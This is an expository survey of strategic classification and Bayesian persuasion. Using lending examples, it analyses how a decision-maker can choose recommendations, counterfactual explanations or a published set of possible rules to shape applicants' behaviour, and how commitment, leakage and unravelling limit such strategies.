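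A sender can give a rational receiver any distribution of posteriors that averages out to her prior. The bank's payoff is 1 if the applicant's posterior is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so the bank should make her posterior exactly 0.5 as often as possible and 0 the rest of the time. Her prior is 0.4, so the bank can do this with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, since 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.4. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that the sender needs only one message for each action, because merging two messages that lead to the same action doesn't change what the receiver does. With a single applicant whose beliefs it knows, the bank can therefore do as well by recommending actions as with any other partial release, such as a set of possible rules.

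Sometimes the best policy is to reveal nothing. If applicants thought there was a 60% chance that saving would count, they would all save without being told anything. They would gain 0.1 on average, compared with 0.3 if the bank published the rule.

### Recommendations about a classifier

*Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse* (Harris, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2021) applied this theory to classifiers. "Recourse" is help for people who want to turn a bad decision into a good one. The unknown state is the rule, which accepts a user if a weighted sum of her features is high enough. The user can take one of several actions, each changing her features by a known amount at a known cost. The designer and the user start with the same prior over the weights θ, and the game runs as follows.

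1. The designer commits to a signalling policy and tells users what it is.
2. The designer trains the rule and learns θ.
3. It recommends an action to the user, following the policy.
4. The user updates her beliefs and takes the action with the highest expected payoff.
5. The designer applies the rule to her new features.

The designer's payoff depends only on which action the user takes. A bank might get a payoff of 1 if an applicant pays off debt and 0 if she doesn't, whether or not it then classifies her correctly. Most of the models so far aim for strategic accuracy instead. Harris and colleagues have in mind a bank where one department sets the rule and another advises applicants but can't change it.

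Users follow the advice if the policy is Bayesian incentive-compatible. For every action a that the designer might recommend and every alternative a′, this requires

E[u(a, θ) | a recommended] ≥ E[u(a′, θ) | a recommended],

where u is the user's payoff. In words, someone who hears a recommendation must expect to do at least as well by following it as by doing anything else.

Subject to this constraint, the designer wants the policy with the highest expected payoff. There are infinitely many possible weights, but two rules are equivalent to a user if they give her the same payoff differences between actions. Harris and colleagues group equivalent rules together, so they only have to choose the probability of each recommendation for each group, not for each set of weights. The designer's payoff and the constraints are both linear in these probabilities, so the problem is a linear program,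 which software can solve.

The saving example has two groups, since saving either counts or doesn't. If s and r are the probabilities of recommending saving in the two cases, the bank maximises

0.4s + 0.6r

subject to

0.4s × 0.5 − 0.6r × 0.5 ≥ 0,

with s and r between 0 and 1. The constraint requires that saving on the bank's advice pays off on average. The solution is s = 1 and r = ⅔. (A second constraint, that people told not to save don't want to, holds automatically.)

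Harris and colleagues prove that the designer's advantage from recommending actions, over both silence and full disclosure, can be arbitrarily large. For example, suppose saving costs 0.1 and counts with probability 0.09. Nobody saves under silence, and 9% save under full disclosure. The best recommendation policy gets applicants to save 90% of the time, but saving doesn't help nine out of ten of those who do it.

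### Computing the policy

The number of groups can grow exponentially with the number of features. If a user has 20 features and one action that improves each, any combination of those actions might be enough for acceptance, which gives more than a million groups.

Harris and colleagues get around this by sampling. The designer draws possible rules from the prior, puts the real rule among them at a random position, solves the linear program for this sample and uses the solution's probabilities for the real rule. With m actions, it needs

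K = (2/ε²) ln[2(m² + 1)/δ]

rules in the sample to get within ε of the best possible payoff with probability at least 1 − δ. For five actions and ε = δ = 0.05, that is about 5,600 rules, however many features there are.

The sampled policy is only approximately incentive-compatible, since a user may gain up to ε by ignoring the advice. The exact solution often leaves users indifferent, as in the saving example, so a small error could make a careful user disobey. The approximation works if people don't act on gains that small.

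### Simulated borrowers

To test the method, Harris and colleagues used data on 9,282 customers with home equity lines of credit. They trained a classifier on four features, such as the percentage of payments that were not delinquent. Each simulated customer had one available action to improve each feature, and could also do nothing. The classifier was right 71% of the time on test data, and they kept the 1,320 test customers it classified correctly. The bank got one point for each customer who took any of the four actions.

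Recommendations did at least as well as silence and full disclosure in every configuration, and their advantage was greater when customers were less certain about the rule. They could not have done worse, because the designer can always recommend what customers would have done under silence or full disclosure. The size of the advantage depends on how much each action changed a feature, which Harris and colleagues chose themselves, and on how hard each action was, which they estimated from made-up expert opinions about which actions were harder.

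They also simulated a simpler case with a single credit score from 300 to 850 and a threshold of 670. Paying off debt adds 40 points and costs a quarter of what a loan is worth. If applicants are spread evenly over the scale and their guesses about the threshold are normally distributed around 670, the formulas of Harris and colleagues imply that the following shares of applicants pay off debt.

| Standard deviation of applicants' guesses | Silence | Full disclosure | Best recommendations |
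|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 10% | 7% | 12% |
| 50 points | 12% | 7% | 27% |

Full disclosure comes last because informed applicants pay off debt only if they are within 40 points of the threshold. In the bottom row, only about 7 of the 27 who follow the bank's advice need to do so to get a loan. The other 20 would be accepted or rejected anyway, though having less debt may help them in other ways.

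### What users gain or lose

According to the abstract of Harris and colleagues' paper, the designer and the user are "never worse off in expectation". For users, this is true compared with getting no advice. Incentive compatibility means that, whatever the recommendation, following it is at least as good for them as the action they would have taken without advice, so it is also at least as good on average over all recommendations.

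No recommendation policy can leave a user better off than full disclosure, because someone who knows the rule can always choose her best action. In the saving example, she loses the whole 0.2 compared with full disclosure. The paper's formal comparisons with full disclosure are about the designer's payoff, and it has no separate theorem on users' welfare. The guarantee to users holds only on average. An applicant who saves on the bank's advice when saving doesn't count is 0.5 worse off than if she had ignored it.

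The designer can prevent this by stating the result of following its advice. Vo, Chau and colleagues study recommendations that come with a true prediction, such as "save this much and you will get the loan", in *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025). They assume that a user either follows the recommendation or stays as she is, so she can compare the two and will never follow advice that makes her worse off. They prove that such recommendations can bring about any response that does not harm users, provided that people with the same features who get the same explanation respond alike.

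Other popular explanation methods don't protect users in this way. In a simulation with 100 users, Vo and colleagues tried LIME, which approximates a complicated model with a simple one near the user's own features. It led 95% of users to make changes that left them worse off. A second method, based on Taylor expansions, left 49% worse off. The approximations exaggerated how much users would gain by changing their features.

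In the saving example, a bank that had to state the result could persuade people to save only when saving counted, and would be back at 40%. But a designer that wants accurate predictions may lose less. On German credit data with simulated responses, Vo and colleagues trained a rule and its recommendations together. The rule scored 0.90 on F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, compared with 0.84 to 0.86 for rules with standard ways of choosing recommendations.

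### Choosing counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation tells a rejected applicant a change that would get her accepted, for example cutting her credit card debt by 20%. There are usually many such changes, and the designer can choose which to mention. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2020), in *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior*, asked which explanations are best for the designer when people act on them.

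In the model, a bank gains P − γ from a loan to someone who repays with probability P, where γ is the break-even probability. The bank picks a set of at most k accepted feature profiles to use as explanations. The limit keeps people from reconstructing the whole rule by posing as different applicants. The bank shows each rejected applicant one of these profiles, and she changes her features to match it if acceptance is worth the effort.

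Suppose γ is 0.6, and an applicant with a 50% chance of repaying could move to a 70% profile at a cost of 0.2 or to a 90% profile at a cost of 0.8. If acceptance is worth 1 to her, she would be willing to make either move. The bank tells her only about the 90% profile because it then makes 0.3 instead of 0.1, though her gain falls from 0.8 to 0.2. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez acknowledge that this may look selfish, but argue that the greater improvement is likely to be better for her in the long run.

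Finding the best set of explanations is NP-hard. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez prove this with the Set Cover problem, which asks whether k sets from a given collection can cover every element. They turn each element into a group of rejected applicants, and each set into an explanation that exactly the groups in that set can follow without too much effort. Anyone who could always find the best k explanations could then solve Set Cover.

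A simple greedy method comes reasonably close to the best possible profit. It starts with no explanations and keeps adding the one that increases the bank's profit most. Suppose there are six equally large groups of applicants, and the bank can use two explanations. Groups 1, 2, 4 and 5 can follow explanation A, groups 1 to 3 can follow B, and groups 4 to 6 can follow C. The greedy method picks A first and then adds B or C, which reaches five groups, while B and C together would reach all six. The profit that an explanation adds never increases as other explanations join the set, a property called submodularity. This guarantees that the greedy method gets at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible profit.

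The bank can make more by choosing the rule and the explanations together. It will then reject some people whom it could profitably accept. An applicant with a 70% chance of repaying would bring in 0.1, but if she can move to a 90% profile, the bank makes 0.3 by rejecting her current profile and telling her about the better one. The joint problem is harder because adding an explanation can now reduce profit. The bank must accept everyone who already fits the profile it recommends, including people it would rather have pushed to a better one. A randomised version of the greedy method still guarantees 1/e, or about 37%, of the best profit.

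Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez tested both methods on LendingClub loans with 20 explanations and on credit card data with 160. Both methods were more profitable than giving no explanations, giving the ones easiest to follow, or giving a varied set that as many people as possible could follow. Choosing the rule along with the explanations helped most when features were easy to change. In the credit card data, most people who responded to well-chosen explanations alone didn't become more likely to repay, but many did when the bank also changed its rule.

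The most profitable explanations can leave some groups out. In the credit card data, the greedy method concentrated on people aged 25 to 59, who were the most numerous, and produced no explanations for people over 60. Setting a quota for each age group spread the improvements more evenly among them.

These gains assume that someone who moves to a new profile becomes as likely to repay as the people who already had it. All change is therefore improvement, whereas in Hardt and colleagues' model it is all gaming. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez say that their assumption is likely to fail in practice. If the applicant with the 50% chance of repaying reached the 90% profile by gaming, the bank would lose 0.1 on her loan instead of making 0.3. The results support telling people about changes that make them better borrowers, but the bank needs other evidence to identify those changes.

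### If applicants have different beliefs

The designer in Harris and colleagues' model has to know what users believe before they hear its advice. In the saving example, suppose the bank thinks applicants see a 40% chance that saving will count, but they actually see a 39% chance. A recommendation to save raises that to 49%, just below what they need, so nobody saves. The bank gets nothing from a policy that it expected to work 80% of the time. Full disclosure would still get people to save whenever it counted, whatever their prior beliefs.

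The bank can leave a margin by recommending saving only 40% of the time when saving doesn't count. Everyone who starts out believing there is at least a 29% chance that saving counts will then follow the advice. By the bank's estimate, applicants will save 64% of the time and keep an average gain of 0.08.

Applicants may also have information that the bank can't see, for instance from a friend who got a loan. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) studies a sender who faces this problem repeatedly and doesn't know how informative the receiver's other source is. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) studies receivers who have to learn the sender's policy from experience, so the sender must balance hiding information against making the policy easy to work out.

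### If the bank doesn't keep its word

Once the bank has trained a rule that doesn't reward saving, it would like to recommend saving every time. If applicants expect that, they learn nothing from the recommendation and don't save. Harris and colleagues argue that the designer is committed because it announces its policy before training the rule. But announcing a policy early doesn't stop the bank from breaking it later, so someone would have to check. Kamenica and Gentzkow give examples where law or procedure provides this check, such as a prosecutor's duty to disclose evidence and the public registration of medical trials.

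*Credible Persuasion* (2022) considers receivers who can see only how often the sender uses each message. A policy is credible if the sender can't gain by changing when it sends each message while keeping the overall frequencies the same. The saving policy is credible because the bank values saving equally whether or not it counts. But to check that the bank recommends saving 80% of the time, applicants would have to watch its advice over many rules. If the bank trains one rule a year, they would have very little evidence.

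Recommendations may work even if the bank is only partly committed to its policy. Suppose applicants think there is a 50% chance that the bank will stick to its announced policy, and that otherwise it will always recommend saving. The bank can announce that it will recommend saving only a third of the time when saving doesn't count. Applicants then expect the recommendation two thirds of the time when saving doesn't count, as before, and they follow it. If they think the chance that the bank will stick to its policy is below a third, no announcement will persuade them to follow the recommendation.

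Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested this kind of game in the laboratory. Senders announced a plan and could revise it after learning the state, and the experimenters varied the probability that the original plan would be binding. Receivers paid more attention to the plan when it was more likely to be binding, as the theory predicts. Some senders, however, acted as if they could not commit even when their plans were fully binding, and so failed to benefit from commitment. The experimenters enforced the binding plans, which made them easier to trust than a bank's description of its own advice.

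### If applicants compare recommendations

Harris and colleagues assume that each user sees only her own recommendation. Suppose that when saving doesn't count, the bank randomly chooses each applicant's recommendation separately. An applicant who is told she needn't save can tell others in the same position, who will then know that saving is useless. If each applicant shares recommendations with five others like her, saving drops from 80% to about 45% and her average gain rises from 0 to 0.17. The bank can avoid this by making one random choice for all applicants in the same position, because they then learn nothing from each other's recommendations.

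That doesn't work when applicants need different advice. *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* (Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang, 2024) gives an example in which a seller privately recommends a product to three buyers, one of whom is very hard to convince. If the product is good, the seller recommends it to all three. If it is bad, the seller almost never recommends it to the sceptic, but often does to the others. If the sceptic reveals that she got no recommendation, the others know that the product is bad, and the seller's expected payoff from a bad product falls from about 0.9 to 0.002.

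The seller can protect itself by sometimes withholding recommendations for a good product, so that a missing recommendation no longer proves the product is bad. Its expected payoff from a bad product is then about 0.22 even if one buyer's advice leaks, a quarter of what it would get with no leaks. Haghtalab and colleagues show that protecting against k leaks can reduce the seller's payoff by a factor that grows like 2^k. With n buyers, a number of leaks proportional to log n can make private advice no better than public advice.

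Counterfactual explanations are more robust to sharing, because each one is true on its own and there is no bluff to expose. But an applicant who hears a friend's explanation may find an easier way to qualify. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez simulated this by sometimes giving LendingClub applicants a second, randomly chosen explanation and letting them follow whichever suited them better. The bank kept a significant advantage even when such leaks were common.

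## Publishing a set of possible classifiers

Applicants who get different advice can compare it and work out what the lender is hiding. A lender that makes one announcement to everyone avoids this problem. It might say that it ignores savings, or that its minimum score is somewhere between 620 and 680. Each statement is true and eliminates some of the rules applicants had thought possible. Cohen and colleagues model such an announcement as a published set of classifiers that contains the real one, and ask which set gives the designer the highest strategic accuracy.

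### What users do with the set

The designer has already fixed a classifier h. Users don't know h, but they share a prior over the classifiers it might be, and the designer knows this prior. The game then runs as follows.

1. The designer publishes a set H of classifiers that includes h.
2. Users discard every classifier outside H and scale up the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1. If π is the prior, the posterior probability of a classifier h′ in H is π(h′)/π(H).
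3. Each user moves to the features x′ that maximise her probability of acceptance, given this posterior, minus the manipulation cost. If several choices are equally good, she takes the one with the lowest cost.
4. The designer applies h to the new features.

Full disclosure amounts to publishing a set that contains only h, and silence amounts to publishing the set of every classifier users think possible. The best set is therefore at least as good for the designer as either full disclosure or silence.

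Many ordinary statements about a rule amount to publishing a set of possible rules. Suppose each possible rule gives every feature a weight and accepts people whose weighted total is high enough. A lender that says it ignores race publishes the set of rules in which race has a weight of zero. If it names the features it uses, it publishes the set in which those features have nonzero weights. If applicants assume the list is complete, the set also requires every other feature to have a weight of zero. A graduate school that says grades in algorithms and calculus matter most publishes the set in which those two weights are the largest.

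Ruling out one feature can encourage people to game another. Suppose applicants think there is a 50% chance that a lender's rule depends on savings, a 30% chance that it depends on the length of their credit history, and a 20% chance that it depends on how many cards they have. If the lender says it doesn't look at savings, the other two probabilities rise to 60% and 40%. An applicant who could open another card at a cost of 30% of what the loan is worth to her wouldn't have done so before, but now she will.

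### A threshold that users mistake for the real one

Cohen and colleagues give an example in which withholding the exact rule raises accuracy from 0.55 to 1. Scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and people at 1.9 or above are qualified. Acceptance increases a person's utility by 1, and each point they add to their score reduces it by 1. The designer can use any threshold from 0 to 2.

If the designer publishes the threshold, the best one is 2. Everyone who starts above 1 reaches 2 and gets in, including the unqualified 45% of the population who start between 1 and 1.9, so accuracy is 55%.

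Suppose users think there is a 90% chance that the threshold is 1.8 and a 10% chance that it is 2. The designer uses 2 and says only that the threshold is one of these. Someone who starts below 1.8 can move to 1.8 for what she believes is a 90% chance of acceptance. Going on to 2 would raise that chance by 0.1 but cost another 0.2, so she stops at 1.8, and the designer rejects her. Someone who starts between 1.8 and 2 already believes she has a 90% chance, so she moves to 2 only if that costs less than 0.1, which means she started above 1.9. The designer therefore accepts only users who started above 1.9, and these are exactly the qualified users.

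People who believed the wrong threshold lose out. Everyone who starts between 0.9 and 1.8, 45% of the population, moves up to 1.8 and gets nothing for it. Users spend 0.205 on average and only 5% of them get in, so as a group they would have been better off if nobody had applied. Cohen and colleagues say of a similar example that the designer can "exploit the agent's prior".

The example is a weaker case for partial release than its numbers make it look. Users thought only these two thresholds were possible, so the designer would get the same result by saying nothing. The 55% baseline is also low, since only 5% of people are qualified and rejecting everyone would be right 95% of the time. However, the example doesn't allow a threshold that nobody can reach.

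Another of their examples shows that partial release can beat both releasing nothing and releasing everything. Half of users start at 0 and are unqualified, and half start at 0.4 and are qualified. The real threshold is 0.5. Users think there is a 20% chance that it is 0.1, a 10% chance that it is 0.5 and a 70% chance that it is 0.7.

- If the designer publishes 0.5, everyone climbs to 0.5 and gets in, so accuracy is 50%.
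- If it says nothing, everyone climbs to 0.7 to be safe and gets in, so accuracy is again 50%.
- If it rules out 0.7, users think there is a two-thirds chance that the threshold is 0.1. Those who start at 0 stop at 0.1, because going on to 0.5 would cost 0.4 and add only a third to their chances. Those at 0.4 have to climb only 0.1 to be certain, so they do. Accuracy is 100%.

### Choosing a range

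If users think the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from a to b, a formula gives the best narrower range, from c to d, for the designer to publish.

If the published range is less than 1 wide, each extra point within it raises a user's chance of acceptance by 1/(d − c), which is more than the point costs. Everyone who starts between d − 1 and d therefore climbs all the way to the top of the range, where acceptance is certain. If the range is at least 1 wide, an extra point is never worth more than it costs, so nobody moves.

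The designer wants people to climb if they are qualified, meaning that they start at f or above. It should therefore set d − 1 equal to f, or get as close as it can. The top of the range can't be below the real threshold h, because the range has to contain h, and a top above b would have no effect, because users already rule out anything higher. The best top is

d = min(b, max(h, f + 1)).

The bottom can be anywhere from a to h, as long as the range stays less than 1 wide. (Cohen and colleagues state the theorem with a stricter condition, that the bottom must be above b − 1. No range meets this condition if b is 1 or more above h, but their proof needs only the width.)

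Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, people at 0.5 or above are qualified, and the lender's threshold is 1. Applicants think the threshold could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.7. The formula gives d = min(1.7, max(1, 1.5)) = 1.5, so the lender should publish the range from 0.8 to 1.5.

| What the lender reveals | Starting scores accepted | Strategic accuracy | Average spending, all applicants | Average spending, qualified applicants |
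|---|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold, 1 | above 0 | 75% | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Nothing | above 0.7 | 90% | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| A range from 0.8 to 1.5 | above 0.5 | 100% | 0.25 | 0.33 |

If the lender discloses the classifier fully, everyone below 1 climbs to 1, and the lender accepts everyone, including the quarter of applicants who are unqualified. If the lender reveals nothing, applicants aim for 1.7, which is too far for qualified people who start between 0.5 and 0.7. If the lender publishes the range, applicants aim for 1.5, which is just out of reach for anyone who isn't qualified.

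Average spending is the same in all three cases because half of the applicants are always within 1 point of the target, and they climb half a point on average to reach it. Under full disclosure, unqualified applicants do three quarters of the spending. In the other two cases, qualified applicants do all of it, and much of it is unnecessary because a score of 1 would have been enough. The social burden doesn't reflect this because it counts only what qualified people would need to spend to pass the real rule, and that rule is the same in every row.

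In practice, only the top of the range matters. Cohen and colleagues mention students who know that a grade average of 3.5 guarantees admission to a college but don't know the exact cut-off. The lender in the example could likewise say only that 1.5 is always enough.

Publishing a range can also get people to move who otherwise wouldn't. If applicants think the threshold could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.7, a range more than 1 wide, nobody moves up without further information, and the lender rejects everyone who starts between 0.5 and 1. Publishing the range from 0.8 to 1.5 again raises accuracy from 75% to 100%.

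Sometimes a lender does better to publish nothing. Suppose people at 1 or above are qualified, the threshold is 1.1, and applicants think it could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.3. If the lender publishes nothing, nobody moves, and it wrongly rejects only the 5% between 1 and 1.1. Any published range narrow enough to make applicants move would have its top at 1.3 or lower, so everyone who started above 0.3 would get in and accuracy would be at most 65%.

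The formula gives the best range, but it doesn't show that a range is the best possible announcement, because Cohen and colleagues don't consider sets with gaps in this case.

### False rejections and false acceptances

Full disclosure minimises the number of qualified people the designer rejects, provided that the threshold is at least as high as the standard for being qualified. If a qualified user knows the threshold and still doesn't reach it, the effort required must be at least as great as the benefit of acceptance. Telling her less wouldn't reduce that effort or increase the benefit she could expect, so no other announcement would persuade her to reach the threshold.

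The same reasoning applies to unqualified users. Anyone who reaches the threshold under partial information thought the effort was worthwhile even though acceptance may not have been certain. She would also have made the effort if she had known the threshold. Full disclosure therefore lets in at least as many unqualified users as any other announcement. Cohen and colleagues state this result only for full disclosure compared with revealing nothing, but their proof works for any published set.

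Full disclosure is best for a designer that cares only about false rejections, but there is no equally simple advice for one that cares only about false acceptances. In the example with thresholds of 1.8 and 2, silence reduces the share of unqualified people who get in from 47% to zero. In the example with users at 0 and 0.4, silence and full disclosure both let in every unqualified person. Under silence, users think 0.7 is the most likely threshold, so they aim for it and pass the real one on the way. The designer can keep them out only by announcing that the threshold is not 0.7. If the threshold is a full point above the standard, unqualified users never find it worth reaching, so every announcement, including full disclosure, works equally well.

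### Choosing from a list of thresholds

The designer has many more sets to choose from when the possible thresholds form a list instead of a continuous range. Suppose scores are again spread evenly from 0 to 2, people at 0.5 or above are qualified, and the real threshold is 1. Applicants think 0.7, 1, 1.3 and 1.9 are equally likely. Eight sets of these thresholds include the real one.

| Thresholds the lender names | Starting scores accepted | Strategic accuracy |
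|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 0 | 75% |
| 0.7, 1 | above 0 | 75% |
| 0.7, 1, 1.3, 1.9 (silence) | above 0.75 | 87.5% |
| 1, 1.3 | above 0.3 | 90% |
| 0.7, 1, 1.3 | above 0.3 | 90% |
| 0.7, 1, 1.9 | above 0.33 | 92% |
| 1, 1.3, 1.9 | above 0.63 | 93% |
| 1, 1.9 | above 0.5 | 100% |

The best announcement is that the threshold is either 1 or 1.9. Applicants then think a score of 1 gives them only a 50% chance of acceptance, so they will climb to 1 only if doing so costs less than 0.5, which is true of all the qualified applicants and no others. Applicants who start above 1.4 climb to 1.9 needlessly, since the real threshold is 1, but average spending is 0.125, half of what it was with the range from 0.8 to 1.5.

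Finding the best set is NP-hard if users can have any prior. Cohen and colleagues prove this using the subset-sum problem, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers on a list add up to half the total. In their construction, people at 0 or above are qualified and the real threshold is ⅔. Users assign a 50% probability to ⅔ and divide the other 50% among thresholds above 100, in proportion to the numbers on the list.

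Thresholds above 100 affect the actions only of people who are certain to be accepted anyway. But naming them makes users less confident that the threshold is ⅔. If users then believe it is ⅔ with probability ρ, everyone who starts less than ρ below ⅔ climbs. For perfect accuracy, the people who climb have to be those who start above 0, so ρ must be exactly ⅔. The prior probabilities of the other named thresholds must then add up to 25%, because 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25) = ⅔. Those thresholds correspond to numbers that add up to half of the total. If the numbers are 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9, for instance, the designer could name the thresholds for 6 and 9. Anyone who could always find the best set could therefore solve subset-sum.

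The proof applies to finding the best set. If the numbers add up to slightly more or less than half, the designer misclassifies only a few people near 0, so the result doesn't rule out a quick method for finding a set that is nearly as good.

If users think every threshold on the list is equally likely, Cohen and colleagues can find the best set in time proportional to n³, where n is the number of thresholds. Their algorithm uses the fact that accuracy depends only on the starting score R above which users end up passing the real threshold. If the designer names ℓ thresholds, each has a probability of 1/ℓ. A user who climbs to a threshold t and passes j of the named thresholds on the way, counting t itself, raises her chances by j/ℓ. She is indifferent if this equals the distance, so

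R = t − j/ℓ.

Each of t, j and ℓ can take at most n values, so R can take at most n³ values, even though the number of sets grows exponentially. For each combination, the algorithm builds the set most likely to produce that R. It includes the j highest thresholds between R and t, always including t and the real threshold. It fills the remaining places with thresholds below R, which users above R have already passed. If there aren't enough of those, it adds the highest thresholds available, since these are the least likely to lead users to move beyond t. It then checks that users would respond as intended, and keeps the set with the highest accuracy.

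In the table, the best set has t = 1, j = 1 and ℓ = 2, so R = 1 − ½ = 0.5. With 20 thresholds, the algorithm checks at most 8,000 combinations instead of 524,288 sets.

### Rules with many features

These results about the best set apply to people with a single score. They also apply to people with many features if one number summarises how qualified someone is and the cost of any change equals the change in that number. Without this condition, even working out how one person will respond to an announcement can be hard.

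A user who faces n possible classifiers has to decide which of them to try to satisfy. Suppose she has an oracle, a tool that finds the smallest change to her features that would satisfy any combination of classifiers she asks about. She could ask about every combination and pick the best, but there are 2ⁿ of them. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case she can't do much better. To find her best response with a probability of at least two thirds, she needs a number of questions that grows like 2ⁿ/√n, even when there are only two features and changes are measured by an ordinary distance.

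The proof uses an example in which only one of many options is worthwhile. Suppose there are 20 equally likely classifiers and no feature vector satisfies more than 10 of them. Satisfying 9 costs 0.49 and gives a 45% chance of acceptance, so it isn't worthwhile. Satisfying 10 gives a 50% chance but costs 0.51, except for one secret combination that costs 0.49. Asking about smaller or larger combinations doesn't help the user identify it, so she has to go through the 184,756 combinations of 10 until she finds it.

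The user would gain only 0.01 by finding it, so she would lose almost nothing if she gave up and stayed where she was. The classifiers in the proof are also very strange, since each accepts only scattered, isolated points. Cohen and colleagues give two faster methods for more realistic cases.

The first method is for linear classifiers with few features. With two features, each classifier divides the plane along a straight line. Twenty lines divide it into at most 211 regions, and all points in a region satisfy the same classifiers. The user only has to find the easiest point to reach in each region and compare the results. With n classifiers and d features, the number of regions grows like nᵈ, so this works only when d is small. With 100 possible classifiers and six features, as in Ghalme and colleagues' loan data, there could be more than a billion regions.

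The other method works for any kind of classifier if costs are submodular, which here means that the more classifiers a user already satisfies, the easier it is for her to satisfy one more. For example, a student who has prepared for exams in probability and statistics will find it easier to prepare for one in combinatorics. With this method, the user can get within ε of the best payoff using a number of questions roughly proportional to n/ε². Climbing towards a threshold meets the condition, because someone who has reached 1 is already part of the way to 1.3. The condition fails if the possible rules conflict, for instance if one rewards opening more credit cards and another rewards closing them.

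The designer also needs these calculations to predict how users will respond to each set it might publish. Real people may not respond as the model predicts, since they would have to weigh many possible formulas at once.

### If the designer could change the rule

In the example with the range from 0.8 to 1.5, the lender uses a threshold of 1 and persuades applicants to aim for 1.5. It could instead set the threshold at 1.5 and publish it. The same people would raise their scores to 1.5 with the same effort, and accuracy would again be 100%, so the range helps only because the threshold is fixed at 1.

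The same is true of the example with users at 0 and 0.4. None of its three thresholds gives more than 50% accuracy when published, but a published threshold of 1 would classify everyone correctly, because it would be too far for users at 0 and close enough for those at 0.4.

A designer may have good reasons not to change its rule. Cohen and colleagues point out that changing a screening algorithm takes significant resources, so a firm may keep one for a long time. A law or a contract might set the threshold, or the people who write to applicants might have no say in it. A scale with a maximum score, as in the example with 1.8 and 2, can also make the ideal threshold impossible. But a designer that can choose its rule should compare the best partial release with the best published rule, not just with publishing its current rule.

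Partial release can still do better in that comparison, because it may reduce what applicants spend. Naming 1 and 1.9 as the possible thresholds classifies everyone correctly with average spending of 0.125, while publishing a threshold of 1.5 requires 0.25. A published lottery that accepted half of the applicants who scored 1 would lead applicants to raise their scores just as naming the two thresholds does, but it would turn away many qualified applicants.

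A published rule works whatever users believed beforehand. Suppose the lender instead publishes the range from 0.8 to 1.5, thinking applicants consider every threshold in it equally likely. In fact, they think there is a 70% chance that the threshold is 0.9 and a 30% chance that it is 1.5. Those who start below 0.9 will climb no further than 0.9, because an extra 30% chance of approval isn't worth climbing another 0.6. Those between 0.9 and 1 stay where they are. The lender then rejects every qualified applicant who starts below 1, and accuracy is 75% instead of 100%.

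The lender can guard against this by publishing the range from 1 to 1.5. Applicants will then not aim for a threshold below the real one, so everyone who climbs will reach it. These applicants would rule out 0.9 and climb to 1.5, as the lender wants. But applicants might guess that the real threshold is the bottom of the range.

### Why the designer chose this set

Cohen and colleagues assume that users believe the announcement but never ask why the designer made it. In Bayesian persuasion, users know the signalling policy, so they can consider what the designer would have said under other rules. Cohen and colleagues argue that users of a published set don't need to know such a policy, because the set contains all the information they need as long as the designer is truthful. Older work in economics suggests that this argument is often wrong.

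Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considered a seller who knows how good a product is and can make any true statement about it, however vague. Suppose the seller has a box that can hold up to 100 apples and says that it contains at least six. Buyers should conclude that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. If the seller says nothing, they should assume the box is empty. Every seller with any apples therefore does better by revealing how many, and buyers can infer the truth even from vague statements, a result economists call unravelling.

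Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who reports to a buyer. As in the model of Cohen and colleagues, each report is a set that must contain the truth. Unlike the users in that model, the buyer has to interpret each report in light of the salesman's motives. In every equilibrium of this kind, the salesman reveals everything relevant to the buyer's decision, because the buyer assumes that anything he holds back is bad news.

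Announcing that the threshold is either 1 or 1.9 fails for the same reason. A lender whose threshold was 1.9 would get 80% accuracy by publishing it, because everyone above 0.9 would climb to it. If it named both thresholds, only people above 1.4 would reach 1.9, and accuracy would be 55%, so it would publish 1.9. Applicants who understand this will conclude that a lender that names both must be using 1. Everyone then climbs to 1, and accuracy falls from 100% to 75%, just as if the lender had published its threshold.

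In general, a lender can't use a threshold more than 1 point above the standard as a false possibility if applicants know the standard and know that the lender wants to be accurate. Unqualified people would never raise their scores that far, so a lender that actually used such a threshold would err only by rejecting qualified people. Full disclosure minimises those false rejections, so the lender would have no reason to be vague.

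The range from 0.8 to 1.5 can pass this test. Any lender with a threshold in that range gets perfect accuracy if applicants aim for 1.5. If all such lenders publish the same range, applicants can't infer a lender's exact threshold from it, and no lender would gain by revealing more. Grossman's sellers are different because those with better products always want to stand out.

This works only if the bottom of the range doesn't depend on the real threshold. If each lender started its range at its own threshold, applicants who noticed would learn the threshold from the announcement. A range that starts at 1 is therefore safer if applicants have unexpected beliefs, but riskier if they think about the lender's motives.

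Cohen and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the choice of set can reveal the rule. In their example, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, people at 0.15 or above are qualified, and the threshold is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. A designer using 0.9 gets 85% accuracy by publishing that threshold and 75% by naming both. (The appendix gives the second figure as 50%, but only people who start between 0.15 and 0.4 are misclassified.) A designer using 0.1 gets 85% either way. Users who hear both thresholds can therefore infer that the real one is 0.1. This inference doesn't harm the designer, who would have had the same accuracy by publishing 0.1. In the example with 1 and 1.9, the inference removes everything the designer gained by being vague.

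Users can also ask why the designer chose its rule. In the example where accuracy rises from 55% to 100%, users think there is a 90% chance that the threshold is 1.8. But a designer that wanted accuracy would do better with a threshold of 2, whether or not it published it. Users who realised this would stop believing that the threshold was 1.8, and accuracy would fall back to 55%.

Milgrom notes that unravelling requires the buyer to be able to tell when the salesman is holding something back. Applicants can easily tell that a lender who publishes only a range is holding something back, because the lender obviously knows its exact threshold. But they would also have to know what counts as qualified and what the lender is trying to achieve, and many won't.

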